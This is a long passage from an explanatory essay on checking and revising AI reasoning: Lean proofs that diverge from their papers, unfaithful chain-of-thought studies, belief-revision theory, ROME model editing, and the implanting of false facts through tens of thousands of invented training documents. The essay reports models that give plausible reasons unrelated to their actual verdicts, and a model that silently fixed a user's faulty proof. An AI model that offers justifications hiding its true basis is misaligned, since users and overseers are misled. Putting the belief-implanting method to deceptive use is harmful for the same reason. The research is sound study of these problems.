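Outsiders know very little about how the model found these results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* relays a report that OpenAI published no prompts at all. This secrecy hardly affects whether a result with a Lean proof is true. It matters more that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched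 the original problems (Leech et al., 2026). A Lean proof spares experts from checking every line of an argument, but they still have to check that the statement it proves is the intended one.

A valid proof may also fail to help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. He said that as a journal editor he would have binned it because it was unintelligible. A checker can certify a proof that no expert can follow, so someone who wants to build on the idea, not just the result, also needs the proof to be understandable.

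### A different proof from the one on the page

A paper need not be correct just because a valid Lean proof accompanies it, though many readers will reasonably assume that it is. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof, so Lean certified the theorem even though the user's argument was wrong.

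They found a similar mismatch in the most prominent AI proof of the year. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5, so the paper claims more than that code proves. Elsewhere, the two differ in both the bound and how they derive it.

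Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, the prize-winning statement is still proved, and the risk is that a reader will use an intermediate result from the paper, assuming Lean has checked it.

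Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This claim is about all possible texts. They still compared particular passages by hand, though they found the work slow.

### Steps that have to produce the answer

The two Navier–Stokes proofs could differ because neither had to follow the other. Some researchers have tried to prevent such differences by designing systems that can reach an answer only through the stated steps. Creswell and Shanahan built an early example, Selection-Inference, from several copies of a language model with 7 billion weights, each trained for one job (*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, 2022).

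The system starts with a question and a list of numbered statements. One model selects statements that seem relevant. It can output only their labels, such as "sent 3", and an ordinary program copies in the sentences, so the model cannot make up a fact. A second model draws a conclusion from the selected statements. It is not given the question, so it cannot work backwards from an expected answer. The conclusion joins the list, and the process repeats until a third model judges that the question can be answered. That third model must then pick the option closest to the last conclusion, again without being given the question.

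One question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system selects the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. It combines what follows from them with a third, that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways increases, and chooses the option of building more runways.

Creswell and Shanahan call a series of steps valid if every selected statement is either given or an earlier conclusion, and every conclusion follows logically from the selected statements. The labels guarantee the first condition, but the second depends on a language model drawing correct inferences, which the design does not guarantee. Their system answered 88.1 per cent of questions correctly on a set of logic puzzles and 78.1 per cent on school science, well above the models they compared it with.

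In 2023 Qing Lyu and colleagues used a conventional program to make the inferences. Lyu (2024) describes the method in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*. A language model translates the question into a symbolic form, such as computer code, and a solver then works out the answer. The method improved accuracy on several kinds of task, including mathematical word problems and planning. Such systems needed special prompts or training at the time, but later models often do something similar without either. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its divisor program when the user had only asked whether the number was prime.

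A solver makes the calculation reliable, but the model can still translate the problem incorrectly. Suppose three boxes hold 12 pencils each, Ann takes 7 from each box, and the question is how many are left. A model might write 3 × 12 − 7, and the solver will correctly return 29. The right translation was 3 × (12 − 7), which gives 15. The code accurately shows how 29 was calculated, but not why the model mistranslated "from each box".

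In Selection-Inference, the model that selects the premises is given the question, and the system doesn't record why that model picked one statement over another. The system also explores several series of steps at once and keeps those that another model scores highest. A bias like the loan model's could therefore still determine which facts the argument starts from, even if every later step is valid.

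### Right answers after invalid steps

An ordinary chain of thought doesn't have to be valid for the answer to be right. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University demonstrated this in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), using small transformers trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a log of the steps a standard search algorithm takes to find the path, followed by the path itself. The algorithm follows strict rules about which square to examine next, so a program can check the log line by line.

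Models trained on these logs found more correct paths than models trained on the paths alone, but they sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a correct path. The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each log was unrelated to its maze, and trained models on them. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct logs, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

So a text can help a model reach an answer without being an argument for it. The pupil's derivation of 56 was the reverse, a good argument that she didn't use to reach her answer. In the maze experiment, anyone can trace the path and see that it never crosses a wall, so even a valid log adds nothing to the justification.

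The models had never learned from human writing, and mazes are a narrow task, so the result doesn't show that the words in a reasoning model's chain have no effect on its answer. Changing those words often changes the answer. The result does show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps before it are valid. Rewarding only the final answer also does little to correct invalid steps that don't make the answer wrong. Someone who wants to use a chain as an argument therefore has to check that its steps are valid.

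### Law, medicine and ethics

No program can check a model's justification when the question is whether to operate on a patient. Suppose a model advises against surgery for a woman of 84 because her kidneys work poorly. A doctor can confirm this premise with a blood test, and it is relevant because poor kidney function makes many operations riskier. The advice also has to hold up against objections, such as that she will probably die within months without the operation.

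The model's advice against surgery should also change if the reason it cites, the patient's poor kidney function, is removed. If the advice stays the same when only the kidney test result is changed to normal, her kidney function did not determine it, and her age may have. A mathematical proof needs no such test, because its steps are enough to establish the conclusion. Poor kidney function counts against an operation only to some degree, and changing the case shows how much it affects the model's advice, which a single answer cannot show.

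The test can mislead if either of two reasons would be enough to justify the advice. If the woman also has a weak heart, the advice may rightly stay the same when her kidneys recover. The model should then have mentioned both conditions, and the doctor would have to remove both to see the advice change.

Law has a similar structure, with the added difficulty of opposing arguments. Bowers and Ludäscher used an American case about whether a disabled woman could sue a hotel over its booking website when she never intended to stay there. They had a model read 164 pages of legal briefs and produce a map of 40 arguments, with 52 links showing where one attacks another and 40 showing support.

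Software can calculate which arguments in such a map are defensible. If argument A has one attacker, B, and an unopposed argument C attacks B, then C defeats B and A stands. But in this case the hotel argued that a lack of information is not a concrete injury unless it has further consequences, and the woman argued that discrimination is a concrete injury in itself. These two arguments attack each other. The map alone cannot say which is stronger, so someone has to read the precedents and decide. (The Supreme Court never did, because it found the case moot.)

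The model also wrote a program to verify its map. The program confirms that every link connects two arguments on the map, but a map full of misreadings would pass the same check. It also prints a message that the order of the briefs is consistent, but the published code never compares dates. The model's output included a note that only an expert could confirm that the map was legally accurate.

In ethics, even the premises may be matters of judgement. No record or test can establish that a promise to a dying friend outweighs the interests of her children. A reader can still check whether the facts in the model's answer are correct, whether the answer addresses the children's interests, and whether the verdict would stay the same if the friend and the children changed places.

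### Arguments for either side

A model that can argue well for any answer can pass several of these checks even when it reached its answer for reasons it doesn't give. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models short stories in which it was unclear which of two people had done something wrong. The two differed in a characteristic such as race, and the story contained a weak clue about one of them. The researchers then moved the clue to the other person. A model that relied on the clue should have changed its verdict, but the models sometimes blamed the same person both times. They cited the clue in one version and dismissed it in the other, and either explanation might look reasonable on its own.

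Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 without planting any clues. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and, separately, whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer. The rate of these contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Better models therefore rarely contradicted themselves about facts, but facts limit what anyone can plausibly argue. Questions of blame leave more room for argument, and the small model in Du and colleagues' hint test nearly always adopted the suggested verdict.

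People do this too, like the participants who defended a face they had rejected. In each of these examples, the researchers had to change the case or compare two answers, because reading one explanation more carefully would not have exposed the problem.

### When good reasons mislead

A good reason can mislead if the decision was made for a different one. Suppose the loan applicant has large debts, and the model cites them although it rejected her for her postcode. She pays off the debts, applies again and is rejected again. She has also lost the chance to complain of discrimination, because the letter gave her no sign of it. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on credit decisions, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually considered, so a sound justification that played no part in the decision would not comply.

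One reply is that the problem lies in the word "because". A model could give the case for an answer without claiming that this is how it reached the answer, just as a lawyer's argument misleads nobody about why the lawyer is making it. Under Bowers and Ludäscher's proposal, users would judge the evidence and ignore the model's account of itself. This reply is sufficient for a theorem, but it doesn't help the applicant at all, because she needs to know what decided her case.

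For someone who only wants to know whether a verdict is right, the reply works less well as arguments become easier to produce for wrong verdicts. Suppose a model can write a convincing legal argument for 95 per cent of correct verdicts and 80 per cent of incorrect ones. A reader who began with no opinion and sees a convincing argument should put the chance that the verdict is correct at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

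Now suppose a model can produce a Lean proof for only half of true statements, and mistranslation lets through one false statement in a thousand. The same calculation gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.001), or about 0.998. The reader learns little from the legal argument, however well written, until the model has also argued the other side.

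## Revising a belief, in conversation and in the weights

Someone who hears both sides of a case may have to give up her initial verdict and anything she concluded from it. A language model's conclusions can change in this way during a conversation or through model editing. To judge either change, we need a standard for good revision.

### What good revision demands

Someone who revises a belief well accepts the new information, keeps her beliefs consistent, gives up no more than she has to, and updates the beliefs that depended on the old one. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known attempt to state such requirements precisely, a theory called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and the theories developed from it still form the core of the field.

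AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. When she revises the set by a new sentence, the result has to satisfy six postulates:

- Success: the revised set contains the new sentence.
- Consistency: the revised set contains no contradiction, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Closure: the revised set contains everything that follows logically from it.
- Inclusion: the revised set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together.
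- Vacuity: if the new sentence contradicts none of the old beliefs, all of them stay.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revised set.

Suppose a traveller believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France, and therefore that the tower is in France. She also believes that Big Ben is in London. A source she trusts then tells her that the tower is not in France. Success requires her to accept this, and Consistency then requires her to give up one of her two beliefs about Paris, though either would do. Gärdenfors proposed keeping the more "entrenched" belief, roughly the one that explains more and is more useful in further inquiry. Far more depends on Paris being in France, so she gives up the belief that the tower is in Paris. She still believes that Big Ben is in London. If she then learns that the tower is in Rome, and nothing she still believes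 contradicts this, she adds it to her beliefs. Since she knows that Rome is in Italy, Closure also gives her the belief that the tower is in Italy.

Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, because a reasonable person may find some claims too implausible to accept from anyone. A chatbot that satisfied it would believe whatever its users said.

Giving up no more than necessary is also hard to define. AGM requires that if someone removes a belief and then puts it back, she recovers everything she lost. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should now believe only that Cleopatra had a child, but the requirement would also restore her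 beliefs about the son and the daughter.

The postulates also don't fully cover the requirement to carry a change through to the beliefs that depend on it. Suppose Ben believes that Ann is in the office because a colleague said so, and then learns that the colleague was guessing. If Ben had no opinion about whether the colleague was guessing, the news contradicts nothing he believes, so by Vacuity he still believes that Ann is in the office. To drop this belief, he would need a record of why he held it, which a bare set of sentences does not contain.

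### New evidence in a conversation

In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether about 30 language models change their conclusions when they should. They adapted a task Ruth Byrne used with people in 1989. The model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then reads a third premise, that she will study late in the library if it stays open. Given this premise, most people answer that she may or may not study late there, since the library might close. When the third premise is instead that she will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read, most people keep the original conclusion.

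The dataset, Belief-R, has 1,074 questions in which the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 in which it should keep it. Five people answered each question, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of question.

Even the largest models, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored at most about 50 per cent. A model that never withdrew a conclusion would score the same, because it would be right whenever the conclusion should be kept and wrong whenever it should be withdrawn. Most of the smaller models came close to this and almost never withdrew a conclusion when they should have. Among the rest, models that were better at withdrawing conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them. Asking them to reason step by step made no significant difference.

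However, the answers that count as correct depend on how people usually understand such sentences. The question asks what necessarily follows if the premises are true, and the student's late night in the library still follows from the first two. The third premise contradicts nothing, so by Vacuity the conclusion should stay. People withdraw it because they take the remark about opening hours as a sign that the first premise left something out. A model that keeps the conclusion may therefore be reasoning more strictly than people do rather than failing to revise. The models that withdrew conclusions in the wrong cases were still wrong, since neither logic nor common sense makes the textbooks a reason to doubt the conclusion. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

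### Revising without new evidence

A reasoner can also find a mistake by rechecking her own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse after they tried.

A model can become less accurate when it reviews its own answers. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and on review corrects 5 of its 20 mistakes but changes 8 of its correct answers to wrong ones, so its score falls to 77. The more accurate the model was at first, the more reliably it must recognise its correct answers for review to help. Outside feedback makes this easier because it gives the model new information. For example, an error message from Lean shows which step of a proof failed.

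Reinforcement learning has since produced models that check their work without being asked. One such check found the wrong sign in the geometry problem that Du and colleagues analysed, so the general claim in the 2023 paper's title is out of date. But a similar check in the same solution had no effect, and a model that writes "wait, let me check" has not necessarily revised anything.

### Evidence and pressure

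Users often ask a model to reconsider without giving it evidence about the question. Suppose a model advises against surgery because a patient's kidneys work poorly. The doctor replies that the laboratory mixed up two samples and that the patient's kidneys are healthy. The model should then change its advice on surgery and on doses of any drug that the kidneys clear from the blood. If the doctor only asks "Are you sure?", the model has much less reason to change either.

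If the model responds to this question by recommending surgery but still reduces the doses, it has changed its answer but not the belief behind it. It can probably also write a good argument for the new answer, so the argument alone wouldn't show whether the belief had changed, but the question about doses would. A test that only counts how often pressure changes a model's answers cannot show whether its beliefs changed too.

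Doubt from a user can be informative. Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and users ask "Are you sure?" three times as often after wrong answers as after right ones. Once a user has asked, the probability that the answer is right falls from 70 per cent to about 44 per cent, because the odds change from 70:30 to 70:90. If users ask equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 70 per cent. A model should therefore consider who is applying pressure and how often such people turn out to be right, rather than ignore all pressure.

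In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly a model holds a belief given only in its prompt. They used false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another language model wrote 20 instructions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. Llama 3.3 70B then applied the fact widely in tests that included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on oven temperature.

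However, Llama often gave up the false belief when a second model argued against it over four turns of conversation. Telling Llama that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense also greatly weakened the belief, even though this instruction contained no evidence about cakes. Llama was right to give up the false temperature, but the experiment suggests that the model could also give up a true fact supplied only in the prompt if that fact conflicted with what it had learned in training.

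A correction made in conversation also lasts only while it remains in the model's context. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so a doctor who asks about the same patient tomorrow will have to mention the mixed-up samples again. Within a long conversation, the mistaken test result usually remains in the context too, and the model has to keep favoring the correction over it.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

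Changing a model's belief for every conversation requires changing its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a well-known method for replacing a single fact.

The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a well-trained model predicts "Seattle". They added noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then ran the noisy version again with one list of activations restored to its original value, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. They did this for 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single list in the 15th layer, at the last token of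 the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the part of each layer that processes each token's list separately.

That stage ends by multiplying a list of numbers, k, by a grid of weights, W. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject, and the product, Wk, as a value that contains what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they first get the tower's key, k₀, by averaging k over about 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". They then adjust a new value, v₀, until the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome", while changing as little as possible how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".

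Finally, they calculate a new grid, Ŵ, that returns v₀ for k₀ and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)uᵀ / (uᵀk₀), where u = C⁻¹k₀.

Here C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and uᵀk means multiplying u and k number by number and adding the results. The change to W is called rank-one because it is the product of two lists of numbers, v₀ − Wk₀ and u.

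The formula changes the value of any other key, k, by the fraction uᵀk / uᵀk₀ of the difference between the tower's new and old values. For the tower, the fraction is 1. Suppose keys had only two numbers, C made no difference, and the tower's key were (1, 0). The value for a building with the key (0, 1) would not change, because the fraction is 0. A building with the key (0.6, 0.8) would get 0.6 of the change, and the model might partly associate it with Rome as well. In practice, C limits these side effects by steering the change away from directions that other keys use a lot.

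An edited model can also give the new location in text that was not part of the edit. In one example from *But is it really in Rome?*, a post about the method, the model places the tower right across from St Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues also tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After almost every edit, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. They also tested similar subjects that should not have changed, such as other buildings in the same city. For these, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary further training on the new fact reduced that figure to 40.4 per cent.

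Even so, a successful edit in a layer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact there. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any fact could equally well be stored in any one of the middle layers. If so, an edit may work by adding a new fact that overrides the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

### What depended on the old fact

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change her mind about things like which country it is in and how to get there from a hotel in Paris. Roi Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects in a 2023 paper on whether edited models get them right.

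An edit to a model's weights can fail to carry over even between two ways of stating the same fact. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might therefore still name the tower when someone asks for a landmark in Paris.

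An edit can also change too much. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. That is plausible for a famous medical researcher, but it doesn't follow from the edit or from anything the model had learned, so it breaks the Inclusion postulate. The researchers warn that edited models make such plausible guesses with no basis in evidence.

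Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, measured these effects precisely by building a small world in which they could calculate the right consequences. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and other subjects, based on the public database Wikidata. Some facts in this world make others likely. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied. The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million weights on the sentences. They also calculated what an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would believe, using

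p(job) = Σ p(job | school) × p(school),

where the sum covers every school the person might have attended.

Suppose the ideal reasoner is 90 per cent sure that Arthur Green went to a school of architecture. Seventy per cent of its graduates become architects, compared with 5 per cent of other people. The probability that he is an architect is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.64. If new evidence lowers the reasoner's confidence that he went there to 2 per cent, the same calculation gives about 0.06.

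The researchers then edited facts in the transformer using a light form of fine-tuning that earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. The transformer learned the edited facts essentially every time, and its answers about other people and things hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer about a second fact, such as the person's occupation, the transformer gave the new answer in only 1 per cent of cases.

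This is the clearest evidence of missing ripple effects, though the transformer was tiny by current standards. It had also never learned the meaning of words such as "not" and "or", so it may have lacked the abilities that revision requires. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

### Edits under realistic conditions

Sometimes the edited fact itself is missing from the model's answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from existing tests and used six editing methods to teach models the correct answers to the ones they had got wrong. Earlier research had reported success rates of about 96 per cent, but when the edited 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 answered normally, the success rate averaged 38.5 per cent. ROME reached 58.5 per cent and a form of ordinary further training 61.1 per cent, while GRACE,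 a more recent method, reached only 1.2 per cent.

Most of the difference comes from how earlier researchers tested their edits. One of the questions is who Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. In the older tests, the program gave the model the correct "Horacio" before scoring what came next, even if the model would have written another name. It also stopped the model once its output had as many tokens as the correct answer, so a model that wrote "Horacio Coppola" and then named two other husbands would have passed. Yang and colleagues found that GRACE's edits did poorly in realistic tests mainly because models gave the right answer and then continued with false information.

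Correcting a model's errors may also be harder than the edits most earlier researchers tried. They usually replaced a true fact with a false one, such as a new location for the Eiffel Tower, and Hase and colleagues cite evidence that this is easier.

Keeping a model up to date would also take many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10 per cent. Their models had at most about 8 billion weights, so larger ones may tolerate more edits. But each ROME edit slightly changes the values of other keys, and these changes can add up.

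### Facts implanted with invented documents

Slocum and colleagues had more success with a less targeted method. They first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the new fact is true, including the evidence for it and its consequences. Language models then write 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers add a marker to the start of each document and train the model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

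They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as claims about news events after the model's training data ended. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared the results with those from convincing prompts and from AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits weights directly. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief.

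Training on documents worked much better. The models used the implanted facts in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. The false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Except for the most absurd facts, the beliefs mostly survived the four-turn debate that had often overturned beliefs introduced by a prompt. The models often defended their beliefs with details from the invented world.

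The ripple effects may be less impressive than they seem, because the documents describe some of the fact's consequences. A model that gives the right safety advice for a bakery with very hot ovens may have inferred it from the new temperature, or its training documents may have included something similar. The planets example is more convincing, since it is further from the basic claim about gravity. The method also needs 40,000 documents for a single fact.

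Some of the beliefs were inconsistent across contexts. A model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong. The model only partly believed the law under the working definition of a belief as a proposition that a model asserts and relies on consistently across contexts.

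The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. It classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained classifiers to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. These detected most of them, but missed all the false facts about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Distinguishing an implanted fact from an ordinary one didn't show that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the classifier may have detected traces of that wording.

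A model may not correct a deeply implanted belief by thinking longer. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, then told it to question what it knew and look for contradictions, and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. More reasoning had almost no effect. In one chain of thought, the model acknowledged that people commonly advise baking cakes at 350°F, but still decided on 450°F. Once it had settled on a belief early in its chain of thought, whether true or false, it rarely reversed it.

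Such a model can find a wrong sign in a geometry problem because the error conflicts with the rest of its working. But a well-implanted belief is supported by thousands of documents that agree with it. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning gives models no incentive to question deeply held beliefs. This puts the two kinds of revision in conflict, because a developer who makes a belief firm enough to withstand pressure also makes it harder for a user with good evidence to correct.

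A possible compromise is to train a model to believe whatever its prompt lists as fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests this by training on invented documents, each paired with a prompt that contains the fact the document assumes. A developer could then change the model's beliefs by changing the prompt. These beliefs were stronger than those from an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned them when someone argued against them over several turns.

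### Whether models have beliefs to revise

In all these experiments, researchers had to decide what a model should believe after the change. Hase and colleagues argue that this is often unclear. If someone edits a model to say that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model could name many other homes, with little reason to prefer one. Similarly, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock. Even for ordinary claims, two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their background beliefs differ. We would therefore need to know a model's other beliefs before calling its response to an edit irrational.

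They also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs. It learned from text by millions of authors who disagreed, and it may represent what a particular kind of author would say rather than what is true. An edit might then change what one of these simulated authors believes but not the others. This could explain why some edits work in one context and fail in another, but so could a poor editing method or a model that is bad at keeping its beliefs consistent. These three explanations are hard to distinguish using only the model's answers.

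They also question the method of editing. Training on a fixed collection of text never requires a model to replace an old belief in response to new information, so there is no obvious reason why a few more steps of the same kind of training should trigger rational revision. However, they mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, which suggests that training may produce some of this ability anyway.

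One reply to these doubts is that a model can have beliefs if it is only partly coherent. Developers train chatbots to be truthful and to avoid contradicting themselves, and Hase and colleagues cite an argument that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. They accept that such training produces a somewhat coherent view of the world, though one much less coherent than people's. People don't meet the AGM standard either, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted the theory as describing what people are committed to believing, even if they don't actually believe all of it. Hase and colleagues also point out that pursuing perfect consistency would leave an agent no time for anything else.

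This reply fits the evidence from implanted facts well. A model used the belief that cakes bake at 450°F in its practical advice and kept it through an argument, so calling it a belief helps predict the model's behavior. The false law of gravity guided only some of its answers, and calling that a belief would lead to wrong predictions about the rest. We can therefore ask how far a model believes a proposition without first deciding whether it has a complete and consistent set of beliefs.

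But partial coherence doesn't determine which other beliefs should change when someone teaches a model that the prime minister has moved out of Downing Street. Slocum and colleagues avoided this difficulty by describing each invented world before training, so they had already decided many of the consequences the model was supposed to learn.

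## What an editable reasoning structure has to provide

If a system records why it holds each belief, it can use that record to find which conclusions to reconsider when a belief changes, so nobody has to work out the consequences in advance. Ben had no such record when he went on believing that Ann was in the office after learning that his colleague had been guessing. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program, which he called a truth maintenance system, that keeps this kind of record.

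### Retracting one premise

Doyle's system stores each belief as a node and each reason as a justification, which links a node to the nodes that support it. A node is "in", or believed, if it is a premise or if at least one of its justifications rests entirely on nodes that are in. Otherwise it is "out".

Five nodes are enough for the patient whose doctor was considering surgery:

- A: The laboratory reported poor kidney function (premise).
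- B: A scan showed a weak heart (premise).
- C: Her kidneys work poorly (because of A).
- D: Surgery would be risky (because of C, and separately because of B).
- E: She needs a lower dose of her drug (because of C).

At first all five are in. Then the laboratory admits that it mixed up two samples, and the doctor retracts A. C has no other justification, so it goes out, and so does E, which depends on C. D loses one justification but keeps the other, so surgery still counts as risky. B stays in because it never depended on A.

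"Out" means unsupported, not false. The system doesn't conclude that the patient's kidneys are healthy. If a new test shows that they work poorly, C and E will come back in. This also solves the problem of Cleopatra's children, because the later report that she had a child supports only the belief that she had one, so the son and the daughter from the novel stay out.

The system also has to avoid circular support. Suppose a pharmacist had recorded the patient's low dose as a sign of poor kidney function, which adds a justification for C that rests on E. Once A is removed, C and E could still support each other indefinitely. Doyle's system therefore requires each belief to have a non-circular chain of support leading back to the premises. If two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their chains back to the assumptions they rest on and withdraws one of those assumptions.

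The system only keeps track of recorded justifications. It can't determine whether a weak heart really makes surgery risky, and if nobody had recorded that justification, D would have gone out with the others.

### Seven requirements

Breaking this example in different ways shows what an editable structure needs:

- Identifiable units: the doctor has to find the belief about the kidneys before she can correct it. In the trained skull network, no single weight opened the mouth.
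- Explicit links from premises to conclusions: if the system stored the five beliefs without their justifications, the doctor could delete A, but nothing would connect it to the drug dose.
- Answers that depend on the units and links: the pupil who knew 7 × 8 by heart could change every number in her written derivation and still answer 56.
- Propagation: a spreadsheet with automatic recalculation switched off contains all the right formulas, but its totals stay wrong after someone corrects a cell.
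- No change elsewhere: when Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also credited him with the first vaccine. A doctor who corrects a kidney result shouldn't have to check the heart scan again.
- Coverage: suppose a loan model's structure includes the applicant's debts, and correcting them does change her score. If her postcode also lowers the score by a route outside the structure, no edit will remove that influence.
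- Units that people read correctly: if "risky" in D refers to a long stay in hospital and the doctor takes it to mean death, she may make an edit that works perfectly and does something she didn't intend.

A structure that covers more of the reasoning has more units, which can make it harder to read correctly, as the payroll program with forty thousand rules shows. Doyle's system propagates changes and leaves unrelated beliefs alone, but only for the justifications it contains. With a language model, someone or something has to supply those justifications, and the model's answer has to depend on them.

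### Editing the chain of thought

The easiest structure to edit is the chain of thought that a reasoning model already writes. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets users edit this text. DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought, and GPT-4o divides it into a tree of topics and marks where the user could usefully add something, such as their holiday budget. The user can add, rewrite or delete passages. Hippo then replaces the original chain with the edited text, and DeepSeek-R1 writes its answer from there.

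Sixteen people tried Hippo and a simpler version in which they could edit the chain as ordinary text. They asked about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the simpler version, and their awareness of the reasoning's assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. Their satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. They rarely edited anything unless Hippo prompted them to, and in the simpler version only four of them typed in their own experiences or opinions.

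One participant told Hippo that the friend tended to "gaslight", and the answer included advice for that situation. But the answer might have included similar advice if the participant had put this information in the question. Pang and colleagues did not systematically analyse how the model responded to edits. Hippo does highlight connections between the answer and parts of the tree, but it finds them by comparing meanings, so they don't show that those parts produced the answer.

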